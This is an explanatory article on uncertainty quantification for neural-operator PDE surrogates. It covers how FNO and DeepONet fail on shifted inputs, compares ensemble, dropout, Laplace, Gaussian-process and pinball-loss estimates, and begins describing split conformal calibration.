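# Uncertainty quantification for neural operators: calibrated error bands and alarms for anomalous inputs

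## What is a neural operator, and how does it fail without warning?

A neural operator is a neural network trained to map one function to another, whereas an ordinary network maps one fixed-length list of numbers to another. Scientists and engineers use neural operators mostly as surrogates, which are fast learned models that replace slow numerical solvers, such as programs that compute how a fluid flows or how a metal part bends. Uncertainty quantification methods estimate how wrong a neural operator's prediction may be. They are needed because neural operators return a complete, plausible-looking field for every input, including inputs that resemble nothing in their training data.

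### From permeability to pressure

Most of the problems in this field involve partial differential equations (PDEs), which tie the rates of change of an unknown quantity in space, and often in time, to known conditions. Take Darcy flow, which describes water seeping through porous rock. The permeability a(x) measures how easily water passes through the rock at point x, and the pressure u(x) is what an engineer wants to know. On a square block of rock with zero pressure along its edge, the two satisfy

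−∇ · (a(x) ∇u(x)) = f(x)

Here ∇u is the slope of the pressure, and f is the rate at which water enters at each point. Water flows down the slope, faster where a is large, and the equation requires that whatever enters a small patch of rock also leaves it. Once f is fixed, each permeability field determines exactly one pressure field. The network has to learn the solution operator, which is the rule that takes a to u. This rule is not linear, because doubling the permeability everywhere halves the pressure.

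A numerical solver lays a grid over the square, replaces slopes with differences between neighbouring points, and solves the resulting system of equations. Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020) produced the Darcy data for *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* this way, on a grid of 421 by 421 points, or about 177,000 pressure values for each sample of rock. Refining the grid makes the solution more accurate but slower to compute.

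That much computation becomes a problem when a task needs thousands of solutions, such as screening designs or working back from a few measurements to the unknown input. Li and colleagues timed a task of the second kind for a swirling fluid. It needed 30,000 evaluations, which took over 18 hours with the solver and two and a half minutes with the trained network. Generating the data and training the network took another 12 hours, but this only had to be done once.

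Neural operators look less impressive when compared with stronger solvers. *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (Huang and Stuart, 2026) matched each problem with a solver well suited to it. On Darcy flow, at errors between 0.5% and 10%, the neural operator was slightly faster than the solver on an ordinary processor and gained roughly another factor of ten on a graphics processor. Its error could not get much below 0.5%. Going from 1,000 to 8,000 training examples cut the error only from 0.92% to 0.49%, and a larger network reached 0.47%, while the solver kept improving as the grid became finer. The neural operator is therefore attractive where a moderately accurate answer is enough, provided that somebody can tell when an answer falls short of that accuracy.

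### How the network computes a field

The Fourier neural operator (FNO), which Li and colleagues introduced, rests on the fact that any field on a square is a sum of waves of different lengths. It starts by turning the permeability at each grid point into a longer list of numbers, 32 of them in the original Darcy experiments. A series of Fourier layers then transforms these lists. Writing v(x) for the list at point x, one layer computes

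v_new(x) = σ( W v(x) + F⁻¹[ R · F v ](x) )

The Fourier transform F splits v into waves. The layer keeps only the longest ones, multiplies them by learned weights R, and converts the result back into a field with F⁻¹. It adds a learned adjustment W that acts at each point separately, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function σ. After four layers, a last step turns the list at each point into a single number, the predicted pressure. Because every wave spans the whole square, a change in permeability in one corner can alter the pressure in the opposite corner within one layer.

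A DeepONet (deep operator network) uses two ordinary networks instead. The branch network takes the permeability at a fixed set of sensor points and returns p coefficients b₁ … b_p. The trunk network takes a position x and returns p numbers t₁(x) … t_p(x), which are the heights at x of p learned shapes. The prediction is a weighted sum of the shapes plus a constant c:

û(x) = b₁(a) t₁(x) + … + b_p(a) t_p(x) + c

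Jha (2025), in *From Theory to Application*, a tutorial that builds and tests both kinds of network, uses 100 shapes.

Computers store a function as its values on a grid, so neural operators still work with grids in practice. An FNO's learned weights apply to waves rather than grid points, so the same weights can run on any evenly spaced grid. A DeepONet accepts any output position, but its branch still needs the original sensors. A model that runs on a new grid may not be accurate there, however. Li and colleagues report errors of about 1% for Darcy flow at four resolutions, but they trained and tested at the same resolution each time. In *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025) trained an FNO on a 16 by 16 Darcy grid and ran it at 128 by 128, and stripes appeared in the predicted pressure. Across test resolutions,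 they report a variation in loss of 1× for Darcy flow, 2× for Burgers' equation (a simple model of a viscous fluid) and 10× for the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion.

Researchers dispute whether this is a flaw of the method. Duruisseaux, Kossaifi and Anandkumar (2025), in *Fourier Neural Operators Explained*, trace many negative results to poor tuning and single out the number of retained waves as a setting that people often get wrong. Sakarvadia and colleagues tuned their networks by a systematic search, so poor tuning does not obviously explain their results. Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, settle part of the dispute by proving that no learning method can guarantee accuracy on a finer output grid in general, because training outputs on a coarse grid carry no information about the values between its grid points. A guarantee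 becomes possible if the true and predicted outputs are both smooth enough, and solutions of many equations of Darcy's type are that smooth.

### An error of 200%, and no warning

The usual score for a predicted field û against the solver's field u is the relative L2 error,

‖û − u‖ / ‖u‖

where ‖u‖ is the square root of the integral of u² over the domain. On a grid, a sum of squares over the grid points replaces the integral. A perfect prediction scores 0, and a field of zeros scores exactly 100%. The score compresses a whole field into one number, which can hide a good deal. Suppose the true field is constant. A prediction that is 1% too high everywhere scores 1%, and so does one that is exact on 99% of the area and 10% too high on the rest. Papers then usually average the score over many test inputs, which hides more.

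Jha's experiments show that this average is a poor guide to error on inputs of another kind. The main test problem is heat in a plate. Jha calls it the Poisson problem, but its equation has the Darcy form, with diffusivity in place of permeability and temperature in place of pressure. The training inputs were diffusivity fields m = exp(w), where w is a random field that varies around zero. Jha trained each network on 3,200 solved examples and tested it on 800 more from the same distribution. Two further tests, with 100 inputs each, changed only the formula, to m = exp(w) + 1 in case 1 and m = 2 exp(w) + 1 in case 2. These changes raised the diffusivity values but kept the typical size and shape of the patches of high and low diffusivity.

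Jha ran similar tests on two problems about elastic materials, and included a third network, PCANet, which compresses the input and output fields before learning the map between them. The mean relative errors were:

| Problem | Network | Training distribution | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | DeepONet | 1.3% | 31.8% | 186.6% |
| Poisson | PCANet | 0.9% | 34.1% | 202.9% |
| Poisson | FNO | 0.6% | 13.5% | 136.1% |
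| Linear elasticity | DeepONet | 0.034% | 18.1% | 66.8% |
| Linear elasticity | PCANet | 0.008% | 17.6% | 65.9% |
| Linear elasticity | FNO | 0.028% | 24.9% | 96.3% |
| Hyperelasticity | DeepONet | 0.032% | 14.0% | 52.7% |
| Hyperelasticity | PCANet | 0.007% | 14.1% | 53.0% |
| Hyperelasticity | FNO | 0.027% | 13.2% | 69.2% |

In case 2 of the Poisson problem, all three networks did worse on average than predicting zero everywhere. Case 2 triples the diffusivity where exp(w) equals 1, and tripling it everywhere would cut the temperature to a third. A network that kept predicting temperatures of the size it produced in training would then be off by 200%, which helps explain the large errors. The same calculation gives an error of 100% for case 1, but the networks did far better than that, which suggests that they had learned part of the trend but lost it further from the training data.

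The network gives no warning of any of this, because it applies the same multiplications to any input array without comparing that array with the training data. A solver can sometimes fail openly. Jha's code for the hyperelastic problem, for example, halts with an error message if the solver's iterations do not converge. The test error gives no warning either. The elasticity networks had errors of a few hundredths of a percent or less on familiar inputs, but PCANet's error on hyperelasticity still grew about 2,000-fold in case 1.

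The network that is most accurate on familiar inputs does not always remain so on shifted ones. In Jha's results, the FNO had the lowest error in every column of the Poisson problem but the highest on both shifted tests of linear elasticity. Shikhman (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families*, found similar reversals across 750 trained networks, covering three architectures and five families of equations. The FNO had the lowest error on familiar inputs in all five families, but on Shikhman's Poisson problem it was the least robust of the three to small perturbations of the input and to a change of resolution. Shikhman measures robustness by dividing the error under stress by the ordinary error. This penalizes the network that starts out most accurate, which partly explains the reversal. Jha's figures are absolute errors and do not have that problem.

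The tasks people want surrogates for also routinely produce unfamiliar inputs. An optimiser searching for the best design moves wherever the predicted score improves, even if that takes it far from the training data. Jha describes a search for the diffusivity field that best serves a heat-conduction goal, in which using neural operators gave answers that differed by about 80% from the true model's.

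### Uncertainty without noise

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or imperfect training, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the data that more data cannot remove, such as noise in a pressure gauge. Training data from a deterministic solver have almost no aleatoric uncertainty, because the solver returns the same pressure field every time it runs on the same permeability field. The remaining uncertainty is epistemic and concerns how far the network's prediction is from the solver's answer after training on a finite set of examples.

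That gap varies a lot from one trained network to the next. Yen, Fu and colleagues trained about 46,000 neural operators on problems whose exact solutions they could compute (*Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators*, 2026). They varied the training examples, the points at which the network saw the output functions, and the random starting weights. The starting weights often accounted for the largest share of the variation in average error. The researchers also found that a reliable estimate of a network's average error can coexist with an unreliable estimate of its error on a particular input, which is the error that matters to someone about to act on a prediction.

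Yen and colleagues stress that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what the network receives as input. If the inflow f in the Darcy problem also varies at random and the network receives only the permeability, two identical inputs can have different pressures, and the network cannot learn which one to expect from any amount of data. Providing f as a second input removes this randomness.

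Duruisseaux and colleagues point out that a neural operator inherits the numerical errors and assumptions of the solver that produced its training data. An uncertainty estimate that treats the solver's output as the truth describes only how far the operator's prediction may be from the solver's answer. The prediction may be further from the pressure in real rock.

### A band for familiar inputs, an alarm for the rest

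A user of a surrogate needs uncertainty quantification to provide an error band for familiar inputs, meaning those from the same distribution as the training data. The error band is an interval around the predicted pressure at each point that is meant to contain the true value. For unfamiliar inputs, the user needs an alarm so that a solver or a person can take over.

An error band cannot replace an alarm for anomalous inputs. If the band's width reflects the errors of around 1% that Jha's networks made on familiar Poisson inputs, it will not contain errors above 100%, and it will look just as narrow when they occur. An alarm cannot replace the band either, because it does not tell the user how far off an ordinary prediction may be.

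An out-of-distribution input comes from a different distribution than the training and calibration data. An anomalous input is a single input that an alarm should flag because the model's error on it may be large. Many inputs are both, but the overlap is far from complete. The network in *φ-DeepONet* (2026), designed for problems with sharp jumps, kept its accuracy when the average level of the input functions changed but lost it when they varied over shorter distances. A change in the input values alone made Jha's networks very inaccurate. *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots* (2026) reports that, for flexible robot arms, designs slightly outside the training range gave smaller errors than designs within it, and accuracy fell only further out. An alarm that flags every departure from the training data would therefore reject some accurate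 predictions.

The opposite case, in which a model fails on rare members of a familiar population, is more dangerous. A test for a change of distribution may well miss these inputs. Huang and Stuart also trained a network to predict air pressure on the surface of cars. Its average error was 12% to 13.5%, depending on resolution, but its error on some cars was much larger. The largest error was on a fairly tall car with strong pressure changes over the hood, which came from the same dataset as the rest.

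Both the error band and the alarm need evidence about the network's errors, and this evidence can't come from the training set. Training adjusts the weights until the errors on those examples are small, so they understate the errors on new ones. The solved examples are therefore divided into three sets. The training set is used to fit the network. The calibration set is kept out of training and used only to set the scale of the band or the threshold of the alarm. For the band, the standard procedure is split conformal prediction, which sets the width from a ranked list of the calibration errors. The test set, which is kept out of both training and calibration, is used to measure how often the finished band contains the truth and how often the alarm goes off.

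Every example reserved for calibration is a solver run that does not go into training. Jha had 4,000 solved examples per problem and used 3,200 for training and 800 for testing, which leaves none for calibration. Each solved field also counts as only one calibration example, however many values it contains. A solved Darcy example has about 177,000 pressure values, but they all follow from a single permeability field.

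## Where does the raw uncertainty estimate come from?

An error band that is equally wide everywhere has to be as wide as the error in the worst places. Neural operators for Darcy flow make their larger errors near jumps in permeability, so a useful band is wide there and narrow elsewhere. A raw uncertainty estimate supplies this shape. It is a model's own guess s(x) at the size of its error at each point, before any calibration. In *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (2026), as in much of this literature, the band is a scaled version of that guess,

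û(x) ± λ s(x)

and the calibration set fixes the single multiplier λ. If s(x) is small where the true error is large, λ has to grow until the band is too wide everywhere else.

### Disagreement between several predictions

The most common way to get s(x) is to make several predictions for the same input and measure how much they differ. With T predictions u₁ … u_T,

û(x) = (1/T) Σ u_t(x)

s(x)² = (1/T) Σ (u_t(x) − û(x))²

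A little algebra shows what this leaves out. If u(x) is the true value, then

(1/T) Σ (u_t(x) − u(x))² = s(x)² + (û(x) − u(x))²

The band has to cover the error of the mean prediction, but the spread s(x) measures only how much the predictions differ from one another. Suppose five networks predict pressures of 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 at a point where the solver gives 1.10. The mean is off by 0.10, but the spread is only 0.014. An error that all the predictions share does not affect their spread, so these methods work only to the extent that the spread tends to be larger where the error is larger.

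A deep ensemble is a set of K networks with the same design, each trained from different random starting weights. It needs K training runs, and each prediction needs K forward passes (one run of each network on the input). *Structure-Aware Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Operator PDE Surrogates* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on Darcy flow took about 10 minutes for one Fourier neural operator and over 100 minutes for an ensemble.

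Two kinds of ensemble take less compute because they need only one training run. NVIDIA's *Uncertainty Quantification*, the documentation for the company's PhysicsNeMo library of surrogate models, describes a snapshot ensemble, which saves several sets of weights during a run whose learning rate repeatedly jumps back up. A checkpoint ensemble keeps the last few saved versions from an ordinary run. The members of both ensembles resemble each other more than separately trained networks do, which narrows the spread without improving the prediction.

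In *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs*, Mouli, Maddix and colleagues (2024) examined ten Fourier neural operators trained on the heat equation to find where their disagreement arises. The networks had learned quite different weights, and their internal values differed from the first layer to the second-to-last. The last layer removed these differences on familiar inputs, because training had forced every network to the same answer there, but on unfamiliar inputs the differences remained in the output.

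Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one network. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share p of a layer's values to zero and divides the others by 1 − p, which keeps the average unchanged. Users normally switch it off after training, but here they leave it on and run the same input through the network many times, with a new random pattern of zeros each time. The Bayesian justification is that these random networks approximate a sample of the networks that are plausible given the data. The method requires one training run, and NVIDIA recommends 20 to 30 forward passes per prediction.

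Monte Carlo dropout's weakness is that its uncertainty estimate depends on the dropout rate, p. Dropout multiplies each internal value by a random factor with mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p), which is 0.053 at p = 0.05 and 0.25 at p = 0.2. Raising the rate from 5% to 20% injects almost five times as much variance, even though the problem is the same. NVIDIA therefore recommends concrete dropout, which learns a rate for each layer during training. This removes the arbitrary choice but still does not tie the spread of the predictions to observed errors. PhysicsNeMo's dropout layers also do nothing in evaluation mode, so a script that fails to reactivate them returns an uncertainty of exactly zero at every point, with no error message.

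Song and colleagues object that dropout throughout the network removes values that later layers need, which shifts the mean prediction and widens the band in the wrong places. They add noise only at the lifting layer, the first step of the network, which produces the list of numbers at each grid point. If v_k(x) is the k-th number on the list at point x, the method replaces it with

ξ_k v_k(x), where ξ_k = 1/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p, and 0 otherwise

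The factor ξ_k is the same at every point of the field, and everything after the lifting layer runs unchanged. A second version draws ξ_k from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance. Either version can be added to a trained network and requires T forward passes per input. On Darcy flow, running 20 passes per input over the test set took about half a minute, compared with a minute for ordinary dropout.

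This is a strong assumption, because the lifting layer of the Darcy network holds only 128 of its 1,196,801 weights and the method treats all the others as exactly right. Song and colleagues support it with experiments rather than theory, and the results are mixed. On flow around car shapes, their calibrated band covered 95% of the points, compared with 78% for the band from ordinary dropout. On Darcy flow, their first version covered 99.9% and the deep ensemble 99.8%, but the ensemble's band was narrower on average (1.73 against 2.73 in normalised units). The abstract's claim of tighter bands than common baselines does not hold in that comparison.

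DiverseNO, which Mouli and colleagues propose as a cheap substitute for an ensemble, gives one network M output layers, or heads, on top of a shared body. Without further measures the heads would learn nearly the same thing, so the training loss rewards them for having different weights:

loss = (average squared relative error of the heads) − λ_div × (average squared distance between the weights of two heads)

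If the heads are linear, two heads' predictions differ by (θ_m − θ_k) · h(x), where θ_m and θ_k are their weights and h(x) is the shared body's output. The first term of the loss keeps this difference small on the training data, so the weights can move apart only in directions where h(x) has a small component on that data. The heads will therefore disagree on a new input whose h(x) has a large component in those directions.

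Ordinary validation cannot set the strength λ_div, because the error on familiar inputs is always lowest with no diversity. Mouli and colleagues take the largest value that keeps the validation error within 10% of the best one, a threshold they call arbitrary. DiverseNO needs one training run and one forward pass. Its mean squared error was 49% to 80% lower than that of a ten-member ensemble, which had to use smaller networks to keep the amount of computation similar, and its uncertainty followed the errors about equally well.

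### Uncertainty about the weights

Bayesian methods start from the weights and treat the trained values as one plausible setting among many. Bayes' theorem assigns each setting w a probability proportional to p(data | w) · p(w), where p(w) is a prior belief about the weights. Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a network with a million weights. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights w*:

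w ~ N(w*, Σ), with Σ = H⁻¹

The matrix H holds the second derivatives of the training loss at w*, including a term for the prior, and measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away. A weight is more uncertain when it can change without making the training errors much worse. For a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 1 gives a standard deviation of 1.

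The full matrix for Song and colleagues' Darcy network would have about 1.4 trillion entries, so everyone approximates it. A common shortcut is to apply the method only to the last layer. Song and colleagues point out that this captures uncertainty about how to combine the features the network has learned, but not about the features themselves.

The next step is to turn uncertain weights into an uncertain field. One option is to draw random weights from the Gaussian and run the network with each draw. The other is to linearise the network, meaning to replace it with its tangent at w*. Magnani, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *Linearization Turns Neural Operators into Function-Valued Gaussian Processes*, take this route in a method called LUNO:

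F(a, w)(x) ≈ F(a, w*)(x) + J(a, x)(w − w*)

F(a, w)(x) is the prediction at point x for input a, and J(a, x) lists how much it changes when each weight changes. Since the right-hand side is linear in w and w is Gaussian, the prediction is Gaussian too. Its mean is the network's original prediction, and its variance is

s(x)² = J(a, x) Σ J(a, x)ᵀ

If the output had a sensitivity of 0.3 to a single uncertain weight with a standard deviation of 0.1, s(x) would be 0.03. Using J at two different points in the same formula gives the covariance between the errors there. The result is the function-valued Gaussian process of the paper's title. For each input function, it returns a random output function whose values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian. A user can sample whole output fields from it, which helps when the quantity of interest is a sum over many points, such as the drag on a car.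 NVIDIA warns that adding up pointwise variances as if the errors were independent understates the uncertainty of such a sum.

LUNO requires no retraining. For a Fourier neural operator, Magnani and colleagues restrict the uncertainty to the last Fourier layer, so estimating it takes only one full forward pass. Most of the computation goes into approximating the curvature matrix, which is done once.

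They compared the two routes on a network trained on only 25 solutions of Burgers' equation. Drawing weights at random raised the root mean squared error of the mean prediction from 0.036 to 0.056, while the linearised version leaves the mean prediction unchanged by construction. The average ratio of squared error to predicted variance, which should be 1, was 1.02 for linearised Laplace and 5.6 for an ensemble of ten. Part of this gap may come from tuning. The researchers chose the methods' settings on a validation set, and a Laplace method has settings that directly scale its variance, whereas an ensemble's spread results from its training runs.

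Magnani and colleagues raise another objection to ensembles. The deviations of ten predictions from their own mean add up to zero, so they contain at most nine independent patterns of error, and the ensemble assigns no variance to any other pattern. The linearised method allows, in principle, as many patterns as it has uncertain weights. This difference matters for sums and for drawing realistic fields, but hardly matters for a band that treats each point separately, because the spread at a single point can still be sensible. Mouli and colleagues object to the linearised method instead. Many very different settings of the weights fit the training data, and a Gaussian around one of them describes only its close neighbours, while the members of an ensemble end up far apart.

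### Comparing an input with stored examples

A Gaussian process can also do the comparing itself. In this use it is a regression method that predicts a quantity at a new point z from a set Z of stored points with known answers. A function k(z, z′), the kernel, measures how similar two points are. The variance of the prediction is

s(z)² = k(z, z) − k(z, Z) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ k(Z, z)

where K holds the similarities among the stored points and σ² is the variance of any noise in their answers. With one stored point, no noise and the kernel exp(−d²/2) for two points at distance d, this reduces to 1 − exp(−d²). The variance is 0 at the stored point, 0.63 at a distance of 1, and practically 1 from a distance of 3 onwards. Uncertainty therefore grows with distance, but only up to a ceiling that the scale of the kernel sets. A process of this kind fitted to errors of around 1% can mark a remote input as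 unusual, but it will not predict an error of 200%.

Distance between raw permeability fields is a poor guide to whether a network will treat them alike, so recent methods measure distance between the network's internal features. REEF-GP, from Vendrell-Gallart, Negarandeh and Bostanabad (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Operator Learning*, freezes a trained network and fits a Gaussian process to its errors:

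u(x) = û(x) + δ(x, input, features at x) + noise

The idea of an explicit error term δ comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan's 2001 work on calibrating computer models. The term represents the gap that remains between a model and the truth when the model fits as well as it can. They called it model inadequacy, and it later became known as model discrepancy. REEF-GP's kernel multiplies three similarities, for position, input function and features, so two points count as similar only if all three are high.

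The computing time of an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of stored points, and a set of solved fields easily contains millions of them. Vendrell-Gallart and colleagues store random subsets of 5,000 points, fit a separate Gaussian process to each, and combine the predictions. Results barely changed when they varied the subset size from 500 to 25,000. The extra training time was about a tenth of an ensemble's, but the method needs more memory at prediction time than other methods. It also needs features that belong to particular points in space. Transolver, a transformer-based neural operator, has such features, but the Fourier neural operator does not have them in the form REEF-GP requires.

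For the pressure around car shapes, REEF-GP had a negative log-likelihood of 2.84, compared with 4.16 for an ensemble and 33.55 for linearised Laplace. Lower is better, and the score penalises both errors that are large relative to s(x) and needlessly large values of s(x). The ensemble did better on some other scores, partly because its mean prediction was more accurate (7.7% error against 8.5%). A weakness of REEF-GP is that it is fitted to errors on the training set, which understate errors on new inputs. The good scores suggest that this did little harm here, but if a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the errors will be too small for REEF-GP to learn much from them.

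PhysicsNeMo replaces the network's last layer with a Gaussian process (GP) head and trains it together with the rest of the network. The head compares the features at each point with about a thousand learned reference points instead of with the training examples, and a single forward pass returns the prediction and its variance. NVIDIA rates it the hardest of its methods to get right. Training can improve the objective by inflating the variance instead of improving the prediction, and the reference points are useless unless they start out among real features.

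The features can also omit what is unusual about an input. Some designs divide each feature vector by its length before the comparison. This discards one of the best signs of an unfamiliar input, because such inputs often produce vectors of unusual length. PhysicsNeMo keeps this information by passing the length to the kernel as an extra number. The network also compresses 384 features to 16 before passing them to the kernel, which may remove whatever distinguishes an unfamiliar input.

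### Training a network to predict its own error

The remaining methods make uncertainty part of what the network learns. Bülte, Scholl and Kutyniok (2025), in *Probabilistic Neural Operators for Functional Uncertainty Quantification*, train a network to produce random output fields and judge them by the energy score,

ES = E‖X − u‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

where u is the true field, X and X′ are two independent random outputs of the network, and E is the average over them. The first term rewards outputs close to the truth, and the second rewards variety.

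At a point where the true value is 1.00, a network that always predicts 0.90 scores 0.10. A network that predicts 0.90 or 1.10 with equal probability is also off by 0.10 each time, so its first term is 0.10. Two of its outputs differ by 0.20 half the time, so the average difference is 0.10, and subtracting half of that gives a score of 0.05. A network that always predicts 1.00 scores 0.

Bülte and colleagues prove that only the true distribution of outputs minimises the expected energy score. When the solver is deterministic, that distribution is a single field with no spread. A network that fitted its training data perfectly would therefore have learned to predict no uncertainty, and any remaining spread reflects how far training fell short of a perfect fit.

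One version of the method uses dropout to generate random outputs, as Monte Carlo dropout does, but keeps several outputs per example during training so that the loss can depend on their spread. The other, the Gaussian version, predicts a mean and a standard deviation at each point. A training epoch takes 1.5 to 3 times as long as for the baseline methods. The dropout version needs a forward pass for every sample (100 in the experiments), while the Gaussian version needs only one.

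A more direct approach is to train a second neural operator whose output is the size of the first one's error. Ma, Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar (2024), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification for Operator Learning via Conformal Prediction*, do this with the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss. Let e be the actual error at a point, s the predicted one, and γ the share of points in a field that the band may miss. The loss at that point is

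(1 − γ)(e − s) if e > s

γ (s − e) if e ≤ s

Suppose γ = 0.1 and the actual error is 0.05. If the second network predicts 0.02, the error lies 0.03 outside the band and the loss is 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.027. If it predicts 0.08, the error lies 0.03 inside the band and the loss is 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003. The loss for an underestimate is nine times the loss for an overestimate of the same size.

This imbalance pushes the prediction towards a high quantile of the error. Suppose the network cannot tell ten points apart and has to give them all the same s, while their errors are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10. At s = 0.055, halfway through the list, the total loss is 0.125. At s = 0.09 it is 0.045. Raising s a little further now adds 0.1 times the increase for each of the nine covered points and saves 0.9 times the increase for the one uncovered point. The two cancel, so the loss has reached its minimum,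 with exactly one point in ten uncovered. (The equation as printed by Ma and colleagues swaps the two weights, which would teach the network the smallest tenth of the errors. Their text describes the weights correctly.)

The second network has to learn from examples that the first one has not trained on, or it would learn to predict errors that are too small. Ma and colleagues therefore split their 5,000 Darcy examples in half. Prediction takes only two forward passes, but the main network has half as much data to train on. In Huang and Stuart's Darcy experiments, eight times as much data roughly halved the error. At that rate, halving the data would raise the error by about a quarter.

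### No guarantee, and seldom a sense of distance

The table compares what each method costs and whether its estimate depends on how far an input lies from the training data.

| Estimate | Training | Forward passes per prediction | Dependence on distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | K full runs | K | None built in |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One run | 20–30 | None built in |
| Lifting-layer noise | Nothing extra | 20–50 in the experiments | None built in |
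| DiverseNO | One run | 1 | Indirect |
| Linearised Laplace | Curvature matrix only | 1, plus linear algebra | Indirect |
| REEF-GP | Gaussian process on a frozen network | 1, plus kernel computations | Explicit, between features |
| GP head | One run, somewhat slower | 1 | Explicit, between features |
| Probabilistic neural operator | One run, 1.5–3 times slower | 1, or one per sample | None built in |
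| Second operator with pinball loss | Two runs on half the data each | 2 | None built in |

Only the two Gaussian-process methods contain an explicit measure of distance. DiverseNO and Laplace give larger estimates when an input excites directions that the training data left undetermined, which is related to distance but provides no scale for it. With the other methods, the estimate can stay small even on an input unlike any in training. Ma and colleagues note that their second network can predict larger errors for unfamiliar inputs, but it is itself a neural operator and may be just as wrong there as the first. An ensemble has no built-in distance either, but its members often disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, so experiments are needed to determine how each estimate behaves under a distribution shift.

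None of the methods guarantees coverage, even on familiar inputs. Each derives the width of its error band from an assumption, for example that dropout imitates the true range of plausible networks, or that the loss is bowl-shaped around the trained weights. The proof for the energy score applies to the ideal minimiser, which a network trained on finite data may not reach. The pinball loss comes closest to targeting coverage, but it balances errors only on the training examples, and Ma and colleagues use its output only as a starting point for calibration.

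Measured coverage varies widely between methods and between problems. Bülte and colleagues computed intervals on Darcy flow that should have contained 95% of the true values. The intervals from Monte Carlo dropout contained 52%, while those from the dropout version of their own method contained 98% and were about three times as wide. The networks were trained on a 64 by 64 grid and run on a 128 by 128 grid, which may have added errors that were absent in training. The dropout version of their method had lower coverage on other problems, with 76% on the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and 86% on surface temperatures in Europe.

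In *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators*, Chin (2026) tested intervals of two standard deviations either side of the prediction on a heat-conduction problem. These intervals would contain about 95% of the true values if the errors were Gaussian and s(x) were the right size. The intervals from dropout contained 77%, and those from an ensemble of five models contained 52%.

Estimates can also be far too large. Ma and colleagues found that a last-layer Laplace approximation overstated the error on Darcy flow by a factor of about 50. Because estimates can be too small or too large, no fixed safety factor can correct them all, and we need solved examples to determine how much to widen or narrow a particular estimate.

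### Splitting the variance when there is no noise

Many papers divide the variance of a prediction into an epistemic and an aleatoric part. The split is meant to help decide whether to run the solver more often, since more runs can reduce only the epistemic part. If the solver is deterministic and the network receives all of the solver's inputs, the aleatoric part should be zero.

Chin nevertheless reports that the uncertainty of a Fourier neural operator for heat conduction is 68% epistemic and 32% aleatoric. The training data came from a finite-difference solver, and the network's input included the conductivity, the heat source and the cooling coefficient at every point. The 32% is the result of how Chin defines the parts:

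epistemic = variance across dropout passes

aleatoric = variance across ensemble members − variance across dropout passes, or zero if that is negative

total = epistemic + aleatoric

Ensemble members differ because of randomness in training, so their spread also reflects epistemic uncertainty. The "aleatoric" part is therefore the difference between two estimates of epistemic uncertainty. By these definitions, the total at each point is the larger of the two variances. Raising the dropout rate could shrink or eliminate the aleatoric part.

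The published figures don't add up either. Chin's table gives variances of 5.23 × 10⁻⁵ for the epistemic part and 2.44 × 10⁻⁵ for the aleatoric part, but a total of 4.93 × 10⁻⁵, which is less than the epistemic part alone. The percentages match the true sum, 7.67 × 10⁻⁵. The printed total may be the average ensemble variance. If so, the ensemble varied less than dropout did on average, and the aleatoric part is positive only because the definition replaces negative values with zero.

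Chin also mentions that smaller models showed the opposite split, with 70% of the uncertainty aleatoric, and attributes the change to the larger model's better fit. But noise in the data cannot depend on the size of the network. An engineer who took the 32% literally would treat some error as irreducible when more data or a better network could lower it.

NVIDIA interprets the second part differently. The variance from its GP head also has two terms, one from the Gaussian process and one, σ²(x), from a small network that learns how much scatter remains around the prediction. σ²(x) has its usual meaning of aleatoric uncertainty when the measurements are noisy, the solver is random, or the simulation is averaged over a limited time. A deterministic solver produces no random scatter, so σ²(x) instead absorbs the errors that the network's mean prediction cannot remove. NVIDIA calls this a learned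 model discrepancy, a term from the calibration of computer models, and uses it to locate where the surrogate is structurally wrong.

This reading fits the mathematics better and leads to different advice, because a larger network or a different design could reduce model discrepancy, while more data of the same kind may not help much. The two terms are still hard to separate in practice, since both are learned in one training process that depends only on their combined effect on the loss. NVIDIA cautions that when the total variance flags unfamiliar inputs well, this may be mostly due to σ²(x), and advises scoring each term separately before relying on either. It recommends using the total to set the width of an error band, because the band has to cover error from all causes.

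## How does a calibration set turn a raw estimate into a guaranteed band?

Split conformal prediction uses the ranked errors on the calibration set to correct the size of a raw uncertainty estimate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the procedure to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. The procedure's guarantee comes from a short argument about rankings, which is easiest to follow when the model predicts a single number.

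### Ranking the errors on a single number

Suppose a network predicts only the pressure at the centre of the rock. Each calibration example gets a nonconformity score, a single number that measures how badly the prediction fits that example, with larger scores for worse fits. The simplest score is the absolute error. With n calibration examples and an allowed failure probability α, the procedure has four steps:

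1. Train the network and leave its weights unchanged from then on.
2. Compute the score S_i = |u_i − û_i| for every calibration example.
3. Sort the scores and pick the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For each new input, return the interval from û minus that score to û plus that score.

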